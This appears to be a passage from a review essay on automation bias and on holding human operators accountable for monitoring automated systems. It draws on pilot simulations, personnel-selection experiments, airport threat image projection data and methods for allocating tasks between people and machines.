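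That is an effect on trust, which isn't the same as monitoring, but it shows that a target can change how people relate to an aid on a different task, even though the aid isn't part of the target. A designer who sets a numerical target for navigation should also look at what happens on the engine display.

An accountability arrangement usually combines a metric, a standard, a record and an interview, and these studies raise the possibility that the standard and the feedback matter more than the interview. An employer could test this cheaply by showing the metric on the operator's screen for a month before holding anybody to it. Operators may already want to divide their attention sensibly but lack the information to do so.

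Training can also vary the priorities over time. In variable-priority training, people practise the same set of tasks with the emphasis on one, then on another, and use feedback to learn how each division of effort affects their performance. This has an advantage over a fixed metric, because no task stays a low priority throughout. Its weakness is that operators who have learned to shift their attention well may still have no reason to do so on a quiet night shift, whereas accountability gives them one.

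### Recent experiments and the tests still missing

The recent experiments on people working with AI that come closest to this question vary something other than what the person answers for. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. The experiment varied how much effort a correction took, but not what participants were accountable for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A small amount of extra work was enough to let mistakes through, so accountability for accuracy would have had to outweigh at least that effort to prevent them.

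*Don't blame me* (2026) put participants in charge of drones and varied their control by changing how many actions they could choose from. Control matters to people who think accountability without it only moves blame, but the study doesn't show where an operator with a given amount of control will look when one metric matters more than another. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) is even less relevant here because its participants had no system to monitor. They imagined approving loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome from 0 to 100.

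Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compare managers' use of algorithms for operating decisions with their use for financial reporting, where accountability is higher. They warn that managers may follow the advice they expect the other party to value, even when this leads to a worse decision. An operator could likewise follow the computer because that choice is easier to defend than following a hunch. But the experiment changes the kind of decision along with the level of accountability, whereas directed accountability would keep the operator's job the same and change which part of it the operator has to explain.

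The most useful experiment still missing would test the goal and the interview separately. One group would be told that the engine gauges mattered most, a second would expect an interview in which they had to justify their work in general, a third would get both, and a fourth neither. Everyone would know that the computer was recording their performance. If the instruction alone shifted as many looks to the engine gauges as it did with the interview, the result would support Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation. If only the combination worked, employers would have a good reason to hold the interviews.

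Such an experiment should name one gauge among several and use eye tracking to count looks at all of them. Error counts alone can't distinguish an operator who stopped checking the fuel gauge from one who checked it and was unlucky. The experiment should also include quiet and busy periods, because extra looks at the engine gauge might take time from mind-wandering when the operator has little to do, but from the fuel gauge when the operator is busy. The automation would have to be reliable enough that checking it usually feels pointless, because operators already have a reason to watch automation that fails every few minutes.

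## Does accountability change how trained operators and teams monitor?

Airline pilots have years of practice at monitoring, and they already answer to examiners, employers and accident investigators. Expecting another interview about their actions may therefore affect them less than it affects students who have never had to justify how they operate a system.

### Imposed and felt accountability among pilots

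In the 1998 study of airline pilots that gave automation bias its standard definition, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested accountability. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without an alert, and it also gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters imposed accountability on some pilots but not on others, and compared their errors.

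Imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, and pilots missed up to 55 percent of the unannounced failures. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, recount that every pilot obeyed a false fire warning and shut down a working engine, although no other cockpit indicator showed a fire. If accountability had made pilots verify the warning, at least a few accountable pilots should have left the engine running.

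The missed failures are weaker evidence against accountability, because an experiment of this kind could easily fail to detect a useful benefit. If accountability cut the miss rate for one failure from 55 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 170 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Testing each pilot on several failures lowers that number, but airline pilots are hard to recruit, and a later study of crews had only 48.

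Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Since all the pilots obeyed the fire warning, the difference in errors must have come from the other failures.

This second result is a correlation, and conscientiousness isn't the only possible explanation. Pilots who understand the automation well may both know where to check and feel responsible for its behaviour. Catching the failures could also have made pilots feel more in charge, rather than the reverse. The researchers found the link in a post hoc analysis, which makes a chance finding more likely, but Mosier and colleagues also found it among students, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

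Pilots' own accounts of the flights weren't very reliable either. Many remembered seeing other signs of the fire that had never appeared, an error the researchers called "phantom memory". They may also have misremembered how accountable they felt.

In their 2017 report, Mosier and colleagues still recommend accountability as a remedy for automation bias. They write that pilots, like other people, put more effort into monitoring when they know they will have to explain how they made their decisions. The 1998 experiment neither supports nor refutes that claim about pilots.

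### When two people share the watching

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with students in the same experiment that compared kinds of training. Forty-eight students flew the simulation alone, and 48 pairs flew it together. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

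Adding a second person made no significant difference to errors of either kind. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If a person working alone misses 31 percent and partners miss events independently, both should miss the same event about 10 percent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six events. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large. Pairs may have lost some of the benefit in communication, since a co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red had to tell the pilot within ten seconds.

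Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because they share it with others. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Having others present can also make people try harder, particularly at tasks they do well, so researchers couldn't have been sure beforehand that a co-pilot would fail to help.

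The 2001 study of 48 professional pilots had similar results, with automation bias persisting in two-person crews and instructions to verify failing to reduce it. All the pilots flew in pairs, so the comparison with pilots flying alone depends on earlier experiments. Two crews did leave the engine running after the false fire warning, and both correctly reported that no other indicator had shown a fire. They may have left it running because they checked the other indicators. But a crew that has decided to keep an engine running is also less likely to falsely remember signs of a fire.

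Later researchers looked more directly at whether people monitor less when they have a partner. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. One task was to cross-check a highly reliable automated process, either with sole responsibility or together with someone else. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two more experiments of this type, and warns in its subtitle that two people see no more than one if both neglect their monitoring.

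According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people are more likely to loaf when their partner performs well. Earlier studies found no loafing with moderately reliable partners, and people sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. Trained colleagues and well-tested machines usually perform well, so the risk of loafing applies to them.

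Loafing may also be a fairly sensible response. If a partner catches 90 percent of faults, a second check prevents only a tenth as many misses as it would if the operator worked alone. Under the rule that operators check when the expected loss from a miss outweighs the effort of checking, the stakes would have to be ten times as high to justify the same check.

The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people searched circuit boards for manufacturing defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected. People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and took their time. The people working with the robot seem to have looked in the right places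 with less attention, so an employer who only recorded where they looked would not have noticed the problem.

If people loaf because nobody can tell who did what, accountability for each person's own checks should help. On similar reasoning, researchers studying double inspection expected the first inspector to keep working hard, because the second could see the first's marks. They expected the second inspector to loaf, particularly as trust in the first grew. An employer could therefore record the second inspector's checks separately and ask about them too. In Skitka's crews, however, both students were responsible for the same events, and a missed event didn't show which of them had stopped watching.

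### A duty to check and a reason to check

Office workers who use AI advice must also choose between relying on it and looking at the evidence. In *Check the box!*, the personnel-selection experiment, 93 people, nine in ten of them students, each chose five applicants out of ten for two different jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening an applicant's detailed pages.

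Two of the three groups were told to verify the dashboard's ratings. The participants who were told they were responsible also read that data protection law required them to check the ratings. They expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, so the study tested a form of accountability, though not a formal interview. The participants who were warned about errors also read how the AI calculated its ratings.

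| Average per participant | Control group | Told they were responsible | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Seconds spent on applicants' chatbot interviews, second job | 15 | 18 | 32 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job, of five | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job, of five | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

The warned group visited nearly twice as many detailed pages as the control group, while the responsible group did not differ significantly from it. The estimates are rough, however, and the data for the responsible group are compatible with anything from about four fewer pages than the control group to eight more. That range includes the warned group's seven extra pages, so the study can't show that a warning works better than accountability.

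Neither instruction led to better choices. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. People who visited more pages did tend to choose more suitable applicants, with correlations of up to 0.49.

The responsibility message may have been too weak. On a scale from 1 to 5, the responsible group averaged 3.5 when asked whether they had checked because they felt responsible, compared with 2.6 in the control group. People in experiments also tend to expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt accountable too. The researchers point to earlier studies in which people performed better when they were responsible for the process of deciding, but not when they were responsible for the outcome.

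Still, the checking rule suggests why teaching people about errors might work better than telling them to verify, both here and in Skitka's training experiment. Teaching raises the operator's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong, whereas an instruction to verify raises the penalty for missing an error. If operators think the chance of an error is close to zero, even a heavy penalty gives them little reason to check.

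Distrust of automation can also hurt performance. Mosier and colleagues describe simulations by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens in which people flew drones with an imperfect automated aid. When the aid often missed failures, participants watched the gauges more closely but neglected their secondary tasks. A warning about errors could draw effort away from other tasks, as accountability does.

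### Do experts follow the machine less?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* compared studies that found automation bias with studies that didn't, and found less bias among experts doing familiar work. But the review grouped the studies after their results were known, and the groups differed in task as well as expertise. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, a difficult task that can itself make people rely more on AI. The evidence is also limited, because only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

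The pilots who shut down a working engine are a counterexample, since they were experts facing an emergency they had trained for. Mosier and colleagues also cite evidence that pilots were less likely to detect engine malfunctions, and air traffic controllers less likely to detect conflicts between aircraft, when automation helped them than when they worked manually. In another study they cite, airline pilots with a heavy workload tended to accept a computer's top-ranked plan even though the computer lacked important information and its plan was not the best.

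The two sets of results may be consistent. In the review, the experts mostly judged one recommendation at a time with the evidence in front of them. Pilots and controllers divide their attention among several tasks, and their automation is usually right. Expertise helps people interpret contrary evidence, but they still need time and a reason to look for it.

An expert crew can stop letting automated alerts direct its attention, but may take a long time to do so, as happened on Qantas Flight 32. In November 2010, an engine broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to a stream of automated alerts, which often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed. Eventually they set the alerts aside, worked out which systems still functioned, and landed safely.

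### How airlines direct monitoring

Moray and Inagaki argued that operators should match their monitoring to a system's reliability, but Mosier and colleagues object that modern aircraft automation is so reliable that pilots would then hardly monitor it at all. Airlines therefore set standards for who monitors the automation and when, rather than leaving pilots to decide how often to check it.

Cockpit procedures assign monitoring to a specific person, the pilot monitoring. That pilot is accountable for missed deviations, which gives less opportunity for loafing than a general instruction that both pilots should watch. The arrangement could encourage the pilot flying to relax, though that pilot is still responsible for the flight path.

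The Flight Safety Foundation's guide also asks crews to look at the flight-path instruments more often, and postpone other work, during phases of flight when the aircraft is more vulnerable to deviating from its planned path. An aircraft that is close to the ground or about to level off after a climb is more vulnerable than one cruising straight and level.

Rescheduling work in this way avoids some of the displacement that accountability for a single metric can cause. Suppose a deviation is ten times as likely in a minute of levelling off as in a minute of cruise. If a pilot moves three minutes of data entry to the cruise, the chance of a deviation during the data entry falls by 90 percent, without any increase in total monitoring.

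Crews can't always reschedule tasks, and an emergency gives them several legitimate duties at once. In September 2007, an engine caught fire on American Airlines Flight 1400 as it climbed away from St Louis. The pilots interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants they were turning back. The NTSB concluded that the delay in completing critical steps, including shutting off fuel to the burning engine, contributed to the failure of other systems.

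In a 2007 eye-tracking study, Nadine Sarter and colleagues found that airline pilots, when nobody directed them to a particular display, watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the indications of what the automation was doing. An airliner's automation has many modes, and the flight mode annunciator shows which ones are active. Pilots often did not realize that a mode had changed, even when they looked at the annunciator.

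Mode changes are easy to miss after an interruption. AeroSafety World (2010) reports on a survey that asked US airline pilots how often they had lapses of this type. In one example, air traffic control assigns a different runway late in the flight, and the pilots reprogram the flight computer but don't notice that the descent mode has changed.

Making pilots accountable for watching the mode display would address the first problem, that they rarely look at it, but might do little about the second, that they look without taking in the change. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found a similar problem with commission errors. People who made these errors spent less time looking at the contrary evidence than people who avoided them, which led Manzey to suggest that some participants had looked without absorbing what they saw. An airline could require pilots to say each new mode aloud and explain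 what the aircraft will do next. The explanation matters more than the callout, because pilots can read out a mode without thinking about it, as Bainbridge's operators did when they wrote numbers in their logs.

### How long would an effect last?

The newer experiments don't show how long accountability keeps working, a gap in the research that Wilkins pointed out. Participants in the personnel-selection experiment, for example, spent at most 20 minutes choosing applicants. A field study would have to follow the same crews for months and compare their monitoring on ordinary flights with their monitoring when they expect an examiner.

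Any effect of accountability on monitoring may fade over time. *Check the box!* cites research on a simulated industrial process in which people gradually stopped verifying additional readings, though they kept checking the necessary ones. Reliable automation also increases operators' trust, and poor monitoring rarely leads to trouble when the automation is working. An operator who skips checks for a year without incident may conclude that they were a waste of time.

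Operators can also learn that nobody asks questions. Suppose an airline announces that it may interview pilots about their monitoring, but doesn't say how often. A pilot with no other information could use a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an interview after the next flight at (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of interviews in the last n flights. If the airline never follows up, the threat soon loses its force:

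| Flights without an interview | Estimated chance of an interview after the next flight | What a penalty of 900 is worth to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 450 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 90 |
| 98 | 1 in 100 | 9 |

An airline that promised to ask pilots about one flight in ten, and did so, could keep their estimate of the chance of being asked near one in ten indefinitely. It would need to choose the flights at random, because pilots who know the date of a check can monitor more carefully on that day alone. Reminders about what the automation gets wrong probably need repeating too. The personnel-selection researchers recommend giving them regularly, because people come to rely on a system that has long worked without errors.

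Frequent questioning could lead pilots to learn less from their mistakes if they find it threatening. Experiments with novice pilots in simulators and an analysis of pilots' reports to NASA about real incidents suggest that people learn from a close call by thinking about what they could have done better. Pilots who had to answer to their supervisors had fewer of these self-critical thoughts. Frequent questioning might therefore get pilots to check more in the short run but learn less, unless the airline keeps questions about monitoring separate from discipline.

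## Can monitoring be measured well enough to hold someone to it?

To hold an operator accountable for monitoring, an employer needs evidence of how well the operator monitors. The number of faults the operator catches is weak evidence when the automation is reliable, because faults are so rare that the number depends mostly on luck.

Suppose a system's automation misses two real faults a year, and the operator's chance of catching one doesn't depend on whether they catch the other. An operator who catches half of such faults will catch both in 25 percent of years (0.5 × 0.5). One who catches 90 percent will catch both in 81 percent of years and miss at least one in 19 percent. If the employer initially considered the two kinds of operator equally likely, a perfect year would still leave a 24 percent chance that it had the weaker one.

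Fifty faults would be enough to tell the two operators apart easily, but that many would take 25 years to occur. The employer could instead plant 50 faults to see how many each operator notices. The weaker operator would catch about 25 and the stronger about 45, so with a pass mark of 36, the weaker would almost always fail and the stronger would almost always pass.

| Share of faults the operator catches | Chance of catching both real faults in a year | Chance of catching at least 36 of 50 planted faults |
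|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 81 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

Planting faults isn't always safe or practical, so many employers have to choose between judging operators on a few results and judging them on how they work.

### Results or methods

Psychologists call these outcome accountability and process accountability. Most laboratory experiments, including those Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, favour process accountability, but nearly all of them lasted a single session.

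Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test. Over ten months, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions about world affairs, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or an equal mix of both. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning.

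The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 75 percent chance to an event that does happen scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. At the individual level, the gap was much smaller, about 0.02.

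A group with no accountability did worst, at 0.411. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to that group at random and gave its members no feedback.

The process group's poor results are odd, since forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in every group. Chang and colleagues suggest that people can learn things from outcomes that the standard methods leave out. But that requires regular outcomes. Forecasters in the outcome group received about three scores a month, whereas an operator with two real faults a year would need almost 70 years to face 137 of them. A forecast can also be scored when the predicted event doesn't happen, because 10 percent may have been a better estimate than 40, but an operator who checks a normal gauge produces no result.

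Chang and colleagues think process accountability may work best where standard practices are closely tied to results. That condition fits checking instruments better than predicting missile tests. They cite Skitka's 1999 flight simulation as evidence that outcome accountability helped pilots improvise, but that experiment didn't vary accountability.

Process accountability doesn't reliably improve judgment. In Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. After 20 of the 250 practice judgments, chosen at random, one group had to explain its reasoning well enough for someone else to reach the same answer. These participants became less confident on the judgments they had to justify, but no more accurate,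 and they didn't change how they reached their answers. A second experiment with a simpler rule for toxicity had the same result.

This discouraging result may not apply to an airline that plans to question pilots about one flight in ten, although Hoffmann and colleagues asked for explanations nearly that often. Their participants already had all the relevant information in front of them, learned the right answer after each practice judgment and earned money for accuracy. An operator who has stopped reading the gauges is missing information, and expecting to be questioned might still help with that.

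### Comparing checks with what verification requires

To judge an operator's methods, an employer needs a record of what the operator checked and a standard to compare it with. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey devised a measure in 2008 that provides both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the measure in detail and reports two larger experiments that used it.

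The participants, all engineering students, supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the cause, and the participant had to order the right repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer could log every check.

The researchers worked out in advance which checks would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings, moderately complex faults required three or four, and the hardest faults required two readings and two adjustments to the system. A participant's score was the share of these checks completed between the alarm and the repair order, so someone who opened three of four necessary readings scored 75 percent. The measure therefore meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard of good monitoring, at least for the period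 after an alarm.

In the first experiment, the 42 students who had an aid completed about 94 percent of the necessary checks, and this hardly changed over two hours. They gradually stopped opening readings that were relevant but not essential. A manager who only counted clicks would have concluded that their effort had declined, when they had learned to verify the aid more efficiently.

### Looking without noticing

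After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted it, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the evidence wasn't especially hard to interpret.

The students who caught the error looked at the readings longer than those who missed it, but only once the readings contradicted the aid. In the earlier trials both groups had spent about the same time on each reading, so a manager who studied the logs before the failure could not have picked out the students at risk of missing it.

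Manzey and colleagues wanted to know whether the students who opened everything had noticed the contradiction and discounted it. In the second experiment, they stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had skipped a necessary check and five had opened everything. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of them remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been far too low. Only one student knew about the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway.

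Strong automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues use the term, was therefore rare in this experiment. Most of the errors came from skipped or inattentive checks, and a log shows only the skipped ones.

Putting the information where people are already looking doesn't seem to solve the problem. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Duley and colleagues, who superimposed the display for monitoring the automation on one that participants were watching for another task. Participants did not get better at detecting the automation's failures.

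Asking operators what a reading showed might work better than recording that they opened it. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall the necessary readings, compared with four of the five who checked everything and still accepted it. Part of this difference may have arisen afterwards, since a reading that exposes an error is easier to remember. An employer would also have to ask within moments, which interrupts the work, because an interview at the end of a shift would mostly test memory.

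### Failures in training

The same experiments suggest that letting people see an automated aid make a mistake can get them to check more, without holding anyone accountable. Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Among the students who then worked for two hours, those who had seen the mistake completed 97 percent of the necessary checks, compared with 92 percent for the others. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early mistake accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

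All of these students had heard beforehand that the aid was imperfect, so seeing it fail must have had an effect beyond that of the warning. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had found the same benefit in 2008, when they exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures during training.

The lesson may apply only to the kind of failure people have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied another 24 participants. Some practiced with an aid that failed to raise alarms, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms became better at catching faults the aid didn't announce. They did not become better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and three quarters of all the participants accepted a wrong one. An employer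 would therefore need to train people on both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

A fault planted during ordinary work tests whether operators notice what they look at, which a log of their checks can't do. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed its use for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

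Airports now measure screeners' monitoring and hold them to it on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, they check the image again without it; otherwise, somebody searches the bag. Many countries require the system, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, and airports use it to identify weak screeners. EU rules require extra training for anyone whose hit rate, the share of fake threats detected, falls below a threshold. Some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the hit rate.

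Planted images can show when detection gets worse as well as who is struggling. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes a study of airport screeners in which the hit rate had dropped by 2 percent after ten minutes of heavy work, then fell faster as the shift went on.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether the hit rate is good enough to judge individuals. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. Their main measure was reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They give a minimum of 0.7 for rough comparisons and 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

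With 50 images per screener, reliability was about 0.43, so more than half of the variation in scores was chance. Fifty planted faults were enough to distinguish an operator who catches 50 percent from one who catches 90 percent, but working screeners are much more alike than that. If a screener detects 40 of 50 images, the measured hit rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 91 percent.

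Reliability also fell as the screeners' scores improved:

| Reliability wanted | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

By the last half-year, the average hit rate had risen to around 90 percent. Most screeners were close to the maximum, so the differences between them were small and hard to measure. About 82 percent of screeners saw too few images in that period for their hit rates to be measured with a reliability of 0.8, and nobody saw enough for 0.9. Airports can pool data over a longer period, as *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends, or replace the easiest images. If an airport with hundreds of results per person can still struggle to rank its staff fairly, a power station that plants a few faults a year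 should use the results to find serious lapses rather than to rank its operators.

The scores predict performance with real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry weapons and imitation bombs through security. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items hidden in bags. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 46 percent higher odds of catching a test item. For a typical screener, that would raise the chance of detection from 79 to about 85 percent. Hit rates were higher on the planted images than in the covert tests, so an airport shouldn't expect a screener who scores 90 percent to stop 90 percent of real threats.

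### How planted faults change the job

Planting faults also changes the monitoring it measures. If an operator faces 50 planted faults a year as well as two real ones, there are 26 times as many faults to find, which gives the operator more reason to look. Airports want this effect because people are worse at detecting things that seldom appear. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about one bag in 34 contained a fake threat. But the employer learns only how well people monitor a system that seems to fail often. If it stopped planting faults, their monitoring would probably decline. If it planted faults only on the engine gauges, operators would have good reason to neglect the fuel.

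Screeners can also raise their scores without getting better at finding threats. They sometimes recognise planted images because they look artificial, and screeners at one airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic. They may also remember images they have already seen. The airport in the study replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year, and at that rate some could stay in use for a decade. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the four-year rise in hit rates came from skill and how much from familiarity.

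An easier way to raise the hit rate is to press the button more often. Suppose one screener stops 90 percent of threats and 10 percent of harmless bags, while another stops 70 percent of threats and 2 percent of harmless bags. A standard measure of how well people tell the two apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The first screener's d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and the second's is 0.52 − (−2.05) = 2.57. They are equally good at recognising threats, but the first is quicker to call for a search. An airport that rewarded hit rates would encourage the second screener to behave like the first. It would catch more real threats, but it would also search five times as many harmless bags, and it would be wrong to credit the improvement to sharper eyes.

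Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend measures that count false alarms as well as hits. At the airport in the four-year study, the system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained a forbidden bottle of liquid, so the researchers couldn't calculate a false alarm rate. Some systems for checked luggage avoid this problem by inserting complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones.

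The most worrying risk is that screeners come to think of every threat as a test. If they see only fake bombs, they may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it hasn't planted anything, which is when they should be most suspicious. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests, which put a real object in the bag. But covert tests are too rare to judge individuals by. The screeners in the analysis had an average of about 2.5 each over four years, so their results depend as much on luck as an operator's record of two faults a year does.

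## How designers decide which subtasks need a person

An employer who can measure monitoring still has to choose which subtasks to measure. The choice is easy at airports, because a screener has one main task at the X-ray machine. Most operators have several, and the one that most needs a person may not be the easiest to test. Designers face much the same problem in function allocation, when they decide which parts of a job go to people and which to machines.

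Wilkins proposed directed accountability with drones in mind. Suppose a company flies a drone along power lines to look for damage. The operator has three subtasks. Flight control means keeping the aircraft level and at the right height and speed. Navigation means following the planned route and staying out of restricted airspace. Reconnaissance means finding cracked insulators and other damage in the pictures. Software can do at least part of each, and the operator can watch and take over.

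### Fitts's list

The oldest method is a list of what people and machines do better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues drew it up for *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a research plan for American air traffic control. In a simplified form, it reads:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
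| Perceiving patterns | Doing routine, repetitive tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a lot for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many complex things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer using the list matches the description of each subtask to the entry it most resembles, then assigns the subtask to the person or the machine. For the drone, flight control needs quick, smooth responses, so it goes to the machine. Reconnaissance needs pattern recognition and judgement, so it goes to the person. Navigation is harder to place because following a route is routine, but finding a way round a storm takes improvisation. The designer can give the first part to the autopilot and the second to the operator, but the list doesn't help decide who should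 notice that the routine part has ended.

The entries also go out of date. Fitts and colleagues warned that they couldn't foresee what machines would be able to do, and software can now find many patterns in pictures that only people could find in 1951.

Bainbridge raised the more serious problem that designers leave the operator to watch the machine. In the foreword to Fitts's report, the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, singled out as controversial the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines should do most of the monitoring. He thought that experiments could settle the question. A designer who applies the list mechanically may therefore give people monitoring work that some of the list's first readers expected them to do badly.

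The foreword also quotes a reviewer, T. Gordon, who warned against treating people as another type of machine, because what they do depends on more than the information they receive. Viteles mentioned morale, motivation and fatigue as subjects that needed their own research. The list compares abilities, so it can't show whether an operator who can check the route will actually do it.

### Asking the people who do the job

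Task analysis starts with the work as people actually do it. Fitts and colleagues interviewed staff at air traffic control centres about what controllers do, what information they act on, and what decisions they make and how many. A designer can put the answers in a table with one row for each decision, then look for the rows where a mistake is likely or would have serious consequences.

The method can reveal a problem that the equipment's designers weren't working on. During the Berlin airlift of 1948, aircraft took off three or four minutes apart, but pilots couldn't keep that spacing as they flew along the corridors to Berlin. After watching operations and interviewing pilots, controllers and other staff, Fitts and a colleague concluded that this was the main limit. The radar and approach control around the airfields had seemed the obvious bottleneck, but better airfield radar would not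 have fixed the spacing problem.

Later interviewers tried to draw out knowledge that experts don't think to mention. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, an expert describes a difficult incident from memory. The interviewer builds a timeline and picks out the moments when the expert had to judge or choose. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what else they might have done, and what a beginner would have missed.

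For the drone, such an interview might show that experienced operators notice navigation faults from the reconnaissance video. For example, the map may still show the drone on course when the pylons in the video are the wrong shape for that stretch of line. A designer who didn't know this might give the video to a second person and take away the operator's best way of checking the route.

Experts can misremember what they saw, as many pilots did after the simulated engine fire, so designers should compare interviews with recordings of the work where possible. Interviews also work poorly for new automation because nobody has yet seen how it fails.

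### Four stages and many levels

The list and the interviews both encourage designers to give a whole subtask to one side or the other. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that divides each subtask into four stages, any of which a machine could take over to a greater or lesser extent. In the drone's reconnaissance, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the software could do |
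|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Point the camera at each pylon |
| Analysing information | Mark insulators that look cracked |
| Selecting a decision | Recommend a second pass or a repair |
| Carrying out the action | Turn the drone round, or book the repair crew |

Each stage can also be automated to different levels. In the decision stage, software at a low level offers the operator several options. At a higher level, it chooses one and acts unless the operator vetoes it, as the Patriot missile system did. At the highest level, it decides without the operator.

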